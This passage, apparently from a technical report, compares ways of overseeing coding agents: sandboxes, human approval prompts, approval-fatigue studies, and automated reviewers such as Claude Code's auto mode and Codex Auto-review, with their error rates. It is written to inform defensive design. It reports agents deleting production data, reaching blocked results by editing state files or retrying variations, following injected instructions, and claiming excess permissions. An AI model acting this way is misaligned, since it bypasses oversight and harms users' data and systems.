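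Most useful agents have more access than this, and each addition weakens the argument. Even in Claude Code's auto-allow mode, ask rules for particular commands and the usual checks on deleting critical folders still apply, and in Manual mode the developer has to approve each new network address. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* promises only fewer prompts, and says that when Claude tries to reach something outside the sandbox, the user can decide whether to allow it.

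Boundary-Bench gives a rough idea of how often such decisions would arise under a strict policy. For the seven impossible tasks, about 8% of the total, someone would have to approve an exception or widen the boundary. Agents ran into the boundary much more often, in about a third of the runs with complete records. Most of those runs were on tasks that had a permitted solution, so asking a person each time would produce many unnecessary requests.

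A sandbox can detect an attempt to cross its boundary and hold it for a decision, but it can't do this for a harmful action through a service it already allows. In the test-fixing policy, installing a package and publishing one both go to the npm registry, and only installing is safe to leave unattended, so the team also needs a token that can't publish or a check at the registry before a release goes out.

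## Approval by a person

An approval gate holds a tool call until a person or a program accepts or refuses it. If an agent tries to publish a package and the harness asks the developer first, nothing reaches the registry unless the developer approves. Notifications, logs and later reviews are also worth having, but they can't stop the release. A notification would reach the developer while the release went ahead, and a log would record it for anyone who looked later. A review might find that the release was bad, but other projects could have installed it by then.

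### What an approval needs

Approval works as a safeguard only if the person can see the whole action and its likely effect, has time to judge it, and can refuse. Many approval prompts show the action but not its likely effect.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The approval prompt shows a permitted tool and an approved recipient, so nothing in it looks wrong. To spot the problem, the user would have to know where the file's contents came from.

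Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
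| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People refused more violations when the prompt gave them more information, but they also refused slightly more legitimate requests. The gain from the combined statement could be due to chance, and the statement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of those violations with either of the two fullest prompts.

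Coding prompts have the same weakness, although the volunteers weren't judging coding tasks. A request to run `npm test` shows the entire command but not what the tests will do. A prompt for the PocketOS deletion would have been little help if it had shown only the API call, because the developer needed to know that the volume held production data.

A person deciding whether to approve a tool call can't reliably depend on the agent's own explanation, since the agent may be mistaken or compromised. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 303 people in which only 8.6% noticed when a compromised agent was misleading them. The approval prompts in Hossain and colleagues' design therefore take their facts from a separate record of the agent's tool calls. The design also requires a new check if a call's arguments change after the person has approved them.

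Refusing a request can leave it unclear what the agent may still do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but carried on with the work, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify whether they are refusing a single request, such as one to read a password file, or ruling out every action that needs the password.

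### Which actions to gate

At the median times above, 50 prompts would take about 28 minutes with the combined statement and 14 minutes with the short descriptions, so a team has to decide which actions are worth a prompt. That depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action, how far its effects reach, and who owns the thing it changes. The table applies these criteria to some common actions, several of which come from Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes.

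| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Owner | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file under version control | Yes | The developer's copy | The developer | No, but review the change later |
| Discard uncommitted work | Usually not | The developer's copy | Usually the developer | Yes, if there is any work to lose |
| Delete branches on a shared server | Only if someone has a copy | Everyone on the project | Possibly colleagues | Yes |
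| Stop a job on a shared cluster | Progress may be lost | Anyone waiting for the result | Unclear from the job's name | Yes, unless the agent started the job |
| Change the structure of a production database | Sometimes, from a backup | Customers | The company | Yes |
| Post a script to a public site | No, once someone has copied it | Anyone | Possibly the company | Yes |

Even a reversible action can need an approval gate. A team can roll back a bad deployment, for example, but customers may have had hours of errors by then. Who should answer the approval prompt depends partly on who owns what the action affects. A developer can agree to lose their own uncommitted work but can't approve stopping a colleague's job on that colleague's behalf.

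"Read-only" is too broad a category for deciding when an agent should ask for approval. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, yet 61.7% said they would never let an agent read sensitive data. Both answers make sense, because reading changes nothing on disk, but nobody can take back a key once it has entered the model's input.

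Salerno and colleagues also suggest that prompts state whether and how the user could reverse an action, and that hard-to-reverse actions require an extra confirmation. This would help with deletion, which can range from removing a scratch file to wiping a customer database.

### What approval rates show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests, and in August it reported 97%. By August, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in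 about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 200 is dangerous, someone who judges every request correctly will approve 99.5% of them and someone who never reads them will approve 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes the two. The automated reviewer described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) also approved nearly every request. In a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's internal agents, 720 needed to go outside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of those.

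Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' responses to plans, 39% of which they reject. This shows that users don't accept everything, but it is weak evidence that they read plans more carefully than commands. A developer may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. Testing how well people judge dangerous commands requires showing them commands known to be dangerous.

### The study of 1,053 testers

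Anthropic tested permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers from a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

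| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Requiring approval from both before a command could run would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked, perhaps because the missed commands were less obviously dangerous.

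Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts after seeing too many. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

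The study has other limits:

- The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, and presumably wanted to finish the job. Developers might be more careful on their own machines, although knowing about the evaluation could also have made the testers more careful than usual.
- Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the study. A reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands.
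- Anthropic was testing its own product.

None of these seems likely to explain the whole gap between 143 and 937, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often working developers catch a dangerous command.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

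Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is consistent with the study if the reviews differ from the prompts the testers saw, for example by being rare, showing the likely effect of the change and going to someone who knows the system.

### Independent studies

People did much better in a study without a product to promote, though the test was easier. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. It probably helped that the prompts described each action in plain language,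 the session was short and unrequested actions were common. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many users would welcome.

Asking people for approval less often didn't improve their judgement. For a second group, a model approved the eight actions it classified as safe and referred the other ten to the person. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, but people blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested ones. A third group set standing rules for categories such as spending and deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The share of unrequested actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Yan didn't establish why, but setting the rules may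 have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

Surveys suggest that many developers know they don't read permission requests closely. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked about seven kinds of action, such as reading secrets and running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. Among careful code reviewers, the figure was 61%. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either, since 70% of developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the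 rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own behavior, though people seem more likely to understate this habit than to exaggerate it.

In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes to code, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny. Inspecting diffs might help because it gives developers something specific to check, but careful people may simply be more likely to read diffs.

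### Actions, plans and finished changes

A person can approve an agent's actions one at a time, approve its plan before it starts, or review the finished change.

Having a person approve the agent's plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding before the agent has done much work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a poor approach, and only 34% because of a risky command. But a plan can't cover what the agent decides later. The PocketOS agent decided to delete a volume only after it ran into an error, so reviewing its original plan would not have prevented the deletion.

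Reviewing the finished change lets someone judge all the code together, but it doesn't show whether the agent read a secret or deleted a remote branch along the way. A log could show this, but only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited agents' actions. A later review also can't prevent effects on outside systems unless the agent only prepared the change and left a person to release it.

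Reviewers of finished code may tire too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub over seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in people's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved and so needed fewer comments. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality.

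*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checkpoints during an agent's work as a scheduling problem. Each check takes time, but the longer a user waits, the more work the agent must redo if it made an early mistake. The paper's model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time. In a test with 48 people, this schedule reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The tasks didn't involve coding, and the model assumes that the agent can redo a failed step. The model can help users decide when to check a long series of edits, but an irreversible deletion needs approval before it runs, however long the check takes.

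A developer could approve the plan, let the agent edit and test the code without interruption, and review the result. The agent would then need to request separate approval only for actions such as a release or a production change, which neither the plan nor the final review can control.

### Agents that learn when to ask

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that users could hardly inspect or control. An agent that learned when its user wanted to be asked might avoid both problems.

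Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, built a coding agent that decides when to ask the developer for approval. Hedwig first checks each proposed action against fixed rules, such as a ban on writing to the production settings folder. If no rule decides the matter, a small statistical model scores the action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how much it could affect and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig goes ahead and mentions the action only in its final summary, goes ahead and displays a one-line notice, or stops at an approval gate and asks the developer. The model updates after each decision, so several approvals for one file make questions about that file less likely, and refusals make them more likely.

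There is little evidence that this works. Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file changes, using invented histories for a cautious developer and a permissive one. Another language model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four, plus two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, who didn't need to be asked at all, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did.

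The larger problem is that an approval may not be a sign of trust. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from tiredness or a deadline rather than a real preference. An agent that treats every approval as trust will ask less often just as its user stops reading, and may then skip a question that the user would have answered carefully. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which could help it distinguish trust from tiredness or haste, but a test with invented histories can't show whether it does.

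Learning from approvals is safest for actions that the developer can easily undo, such as routine edits, because failing to ask then does little harm. A fixed rule should require approval for deletions, releases and changes to production, however many times the developer has approved them before.

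## Approval by a classifier

A second language model can take the developer's place at an approval gate, as in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review. The developer answers far fewer prompts, but a session's safety then depends heavily on how often the reviewing model is wrong.

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, mainly for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made auto mode the default on every plan.

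### How auto mode handles a tool call

In one case from Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the steps that each of these calls would go through in auto mode:

1. The harness applies the developer's own deny, ask and narrow allow rules.
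2. The harness lets through actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Edits to some protected files, such as git's internal data and Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier instead.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to MCP servers and file changes outside the project.
4. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the task.

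Listing the branches changes nothing, so it passes at the second step, but the deletion goes to the classifier. In the March design, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags the call, the same model reads the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic says auto mode would block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and the user may have meant only their local branches.

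The classifier follows rules written in prose. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides the blocking rules into hard and soft denials. Hard denials apply whatever the user says, and the built-in one covers sending private data outside. The user can override a soft denial by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The user's messages therefore strongly influence what the classifier allows. While preparing their Ajar tests, Sharma and colleagues put the instruction for a call in the user's message, and auto mode allowed every call.

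A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". The classifier enforces it by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit can stop applying if the harness drops that message when shortening a long conversation. An ask or deny rule would still apply.

By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories already configured for it. A company has to describe its other servers and storage, also in prose, or the classifier will block some routine work.

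### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. The harness removes the agent's prose and the output of its tools.

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If an agent writes that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier, the classifier doesn't see that claim and has to look for the approval in the user's own messages.

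Removing tool output keeps hostile text away from the classifier. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's keys to an outside address, the classifier never reads it. The classifier does see any command to send the keys, and nothing the user wrote supports that command. But it also loses useful facts. If an agent tries to stop "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

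The classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's prose and tool output, possibly because a short transcript is easier to read. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Since March, Anthropic has again let the classifier see some facts that the harness can collect itself. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any. Including CLAUDE.md seems riskier. It lets one instruction guide both the agent and the classifier, but a stranger who wrote the file could influence both. Anthropic already ignores classifier rules in a project's settings files because a stranger who wrote the repository could use them to get actions approved.

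A separate probe scans tool output before the agent reads it. If a web page or file seems to contain an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning and passes the text on. Such an attack works only if the agent follows the text anyway and then produces a call that the classifier accepts as safe and in line with the user's request.

### Subagents and repeated refusals

A classifier that saw only a subagent's conversation could mistake the main agent's instructions for a user's request, so auto mode reviews the task before the subagent starts. It also checks each of the subagent's actions and reviews the subagent's full history at the end. If this final review raises a concern, the harness adds a warning to the results but still delivers them. Anthropic described the check on the initial task in March, but according to its current documentation, versions before 2.1.178 didn't perform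 it.

After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the developer to approve the action. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals. Without these limits, an agent could keep proposing variations of a blocked action until the classifier accepted one.

In unattended runs, the agent usually has nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such runs when they reached the limit. Now it still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. This prevents a few mistaken refusals from ending a long job, but it also means that an agent that keeps trying blocked actions is no longer forced to stop.

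### Codex's Auto-review

Auto-review applies only where Codex would otherwise stop to ask a person for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists these cases, which include commands that need to leave the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits outside the writable folders and MCP calls that require approval. A separate Codex agent reviews the request and can run read-only checks. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

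| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary or use a tool that needs approval |
| Agent's prose | Withheld | Visible messages included, hidden reasoning withheld |
| Tool output | Withheld | Relevant output included |
| Message after a refusal | Usually just "Blocked by classifier" | The reviewer's reasons |
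| Response to repeated refusals | Asks the developer after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Codex's reviewer has more evidence than auto mode's classifier, but it also reads text that an attacker or a mistaken agent may have written. It never reviews harmful commands that stay inside the sandbox, such as one that deletes uncommitted work in the project folder.

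In the sample of internal actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, the reviewer refused seven actions. Codex found a safer route after four of these refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer also approved 99.1%. This is only a rough measure of unnecessary blocking, because the users may have approved some requests that they should have refused.

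OpenAI tested safety mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run external code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the reviewer missed 9.8% of injections, though OpenAI says most of the missed cases weren't serious. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox.

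### The March error rates

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Anthropic measured both in March 2026.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
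| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate matters most for everyday work, but it is imprecise. It comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

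In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but too readily treated the user's words as consent. For instance, when a user had said "clean up the PR", the classifier took this as permission for a force-push.

What these rates mean in practice depends on how common dangerous calls are. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls that reach the classifier, and 10 of them are dangerous. Nobody has published the real share, so the 10 is only an assumption. At the March rates, the expected results are:

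| | Dangerous calls | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8.3 | 40 |
| Allowed | 1.7 | 9,950 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |

About 17% of blocked calls would be dangerous (8.3 ÷ (8.3 + 40)). About five in six would be harmless, even though the classifier blocks only one harmless call in 250. If just one call in 10,000 were dangerous, 98% of blocked calls would be harmless.

The first stage alone would block about 849 harmless calls and miss 0.7 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage prevents about 800 of those mistaken blocks but lets through about one more dangerous call.

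A mistaken refusal usually does little harm, because the agent tries something else. But a developer can also approve a blocked action by hand, and one who finds that most refusals are mistaken may start approving blocked actions without checking them. Because refusals can be mistaken, counting them is also a poor way to measure safety. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at its customer Gusto included a refusal, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but doesn't say how many of those refusals were correct.

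### Why AmPermBench found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent test of auto mode and found a much higher miss rate. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for work involved in running software systems. Each makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which things the agent may change, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. For example, a request might ask the agent to remove old build files without specifying which ones. The researchers judged 253 actions that changed something and compared auto mode's decisions with the right answers.

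Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions. The classifier never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files in the project folder. It missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 it did review.

The unreviewed edits therefore account for only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between this result and Anthropic's 17%. They mattered most in clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect as the command without going through the classifier. Reviewing such edits later in version control works for source code, but it may be too late if another program acts on the edited file first.

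Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. AmPermBench contains only cases where it is unclear what the user has agreed to, which is the kind of judgement the classifier had already got wrong in Anthropic's own tests. The two studies also had different ways of deciding which actions were dangerous.

The classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. A stricter classifier wouldn't have solved the problem, because the request lacked the information needed to distinguish the two. The developer who wrote the request could often have supplied that information.

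Most real requests are less ambiguous than those in the study, so the 81.0% is not an everyday rate. The 0.4% is not a guarantee either. The study also tested auto mode soon after its launch, and Anthropic has since replaced the classifier's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Sonnet 5 and added many rules.

### Later tests, arranged by Anthropic

Anthropic published more favourable results in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on several plans. It ran or commissioned all the tests, including the study of 1,053 paid testers.

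In a two-week trial with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that the classifier missed, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. Anthropic didn't report whether the stronger classifier also blocked more harmless work.

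The prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs also covered auto mode, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is good evidence that the product as a whole resists prompt injection, but weak evidence that the classifier is effective, because Anthropic's latest models had resisted almost every attack even with permission checks switched off.

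In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with Auto-review on, compared with 19.03% with full access. Some of that reduction may have come from the sandbox, which full access also removes. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current rate may be different.

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

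The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what triggers a flag. If auto mode sessions were more likely to be flagged for minor problems, a smaller share of their flagged sessions would involve serious harm, even if serious harm were just as common overall. Anthropic didn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged.

Software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He also doubts that any version could catch harm hidden in a package that the agent runs on a project's instructions. He prefers to keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach.

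Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode in most of a small number of runs. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and network control. This reply is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on safety in Anthropic's August announcement, but it fits the evidence better.

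### Showing the approver what a command did

A classifier that reads only the text of a command can't tell what `npm test` will do, just as a person can't. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. In one project, the clean-up step removes only the build folder, but in another, the identical command also removes the source code and the project's history.

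Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and records what the command does.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of files changed, credentials read, output produced and connections attempted.
4. A separate model compares the report with the user's request.
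5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 development tasks in which an obvious approach causes harm, and on 102 tasks of their own in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of the 102 also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

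| Approval | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden behaviour | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in its own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because the harness, agent and reviewing model were the same in both. The reviewing model was GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures for auto mode reflect its rules and procedure but not the model that Anthropic normally uses.

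Another test shows that Caper's approver needs a report of a command's observed effects to reliably clear harmless commands. Without any report of the effects, it still prevented much of the harm, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects by reading the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver blocked just as many safe twins. With observed effects, harm was 7.8% and the approver blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins.

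On SABER, the report raised the cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

Caper's main limit is that restoring a snapshot can't undo anything outside the container. It therefore switches the network off, so the report can show that a command tried to contact a service but not what the service would have done. For the PocketOS deletion, it would have shown an attempt to reach Railway but not the loss of the database. Caper also doesn't review file edits, and a program could behave differently the next time it runs. Wu and colleagues ran each task once and didn't test attackers who had adapted to the system.

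### When a classifier can replace a person

The choice between a classifier and a human reviewer depends on how well the person would review the action and how much damage a miss would do. In March, Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action. Its later study suggests that few people stay that careful through a long series of prompts. For routine commands on a developer's own machine, a classifier that misses perhaps one dangerous action in six is probably better than a person who approves nearly everything, especially if a sandbox limits the damage from a miss.

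Classifiers can also catch excessive access that a busy person might overlook. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the user had requested.

The error rates support Anthropic's exception for high-stakes production changes, which it leaves to human review. A miss rate of 17%, or even 7%, is too high when one miss could destroy a company's data. The classifier is also least reliable when a request is ambiguous, whereas the person who made the request can say what they meant. Someone who runs the system may also know things the classifier was never shown, such as which storage volume holds customer records.

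Auto mode can accommodate this exception through ask rules. An ask rule for a particular command, such as the one that deploys to production, always prompts the developer, and the classifier can't approve the command instead. With only a few such rules, prompts should be rare enough for people to read them. But an agent could still avoid the prompt by reaching the same service through a script.

An unattended agent has no one to answer an approval prompt. For automated builds, Claude Code has a `dontAsk` mode, which runs only read-only commands and commands the team has allowed in advance. It refuses every call that would otherwise need approval. This mode works better than a classifier when the team knows beforehand which commands a job needs. It is less useful for open-ended work such as fixing an unfamiliar bug, where the team can't list the commands in advance and has to rely more on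 limiting what the agent can reach.

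## Keeping credentials and direct writes away from the agent

Most of the checks described so far run before a request leaves the developer's machine, and the service that receives it has no record of them. The service checks for a valid credential and normally carries out any request that credential allows.

Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Suppose a developer's harness blocks every command that deletes a repository, but a test run prints the developer's GitHub token in a public build log. Anyone who reads the log can use the token to delete the repository from their own computer, where the developer's deny rules, sandbox and approval prompts don't apply.

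Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether the request is allowed. A service can use a valid token to check both, but it can't tell from the token whether the user wanted this particular action, because an agent presents the same token whether it is deleting the right repository or the wrong one.

### Scope, expiry, identity and isolation

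A team can limit what a credential allows, make it expire sooner, tie it to one agent or prevent the agent from accessing it. The table shows the effect of each measure when an agent that opens pull requests with a GitHub token follows malicious instructions in an issue.

| Measure | Example | What it prevents | What the deceived agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The token covers pull requests in one repository | Damage to other repositories | Open a harmful pull request in that one |
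| Expiry | The token lasts an hour | Use of a stolen token the next day | Anything the token covers, for an hour |
| Identity | The token works only with a key that the agent holds | Use of a stolen token without that key | Anything the token covers |
| Isolation | A proxy outside the sandbox adds the token to requests | Theft of the token | Send harmful requests through the proxy |

A deceived agent can give a credential away or misuse it. Expiry, identity and isolation mostly protect against theft. Only scope limits misuse while the credential is valid, so they can't make up for a token that grants too much access.

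Expiry helps most with credentials that people have forgotten, like the one the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file. It does little to stop an agent from misusing a token that is still valid, since an agent can do serious damage in seconds.

Giving each agent its own identity lets a service record which agent acted and withdraw that agent's access without affecting the others. OpenFGA's *task based authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission system, shows how to link permissions to both a task and an agent, so that the check fails if a different agent tries to use them. Subagents start with no permissions, and the system's operator deletes the task's permissions when the task ends. These controls do not stop an agent from making a bad request that its permissions allow.

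An automated job can also use workload identity federation, in which it proves its identity to a provider and receives a temporary credential. GitHub supports this for scheduled Claude Code jobs, so a team doesn't have to store a long-lived Anthropic key.

With credential isolation, the agent sends its request without a token, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the token and forwards the request. But the proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request to add a token, and the default proxy in Anthropic's sandbox doesn't do this. Anthropic's deployment guide also lists credentials with broad permissions at an allowed address as a remaining risk.

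A proxy that adds a powerful token to every request to a given address becomes a confused deputy, because it uses its own access for whoever sent the request. It needs its own rules about what to forward, such as allowing requests to read issues but refusing requests to delete a repository.

### Permission for one transfer

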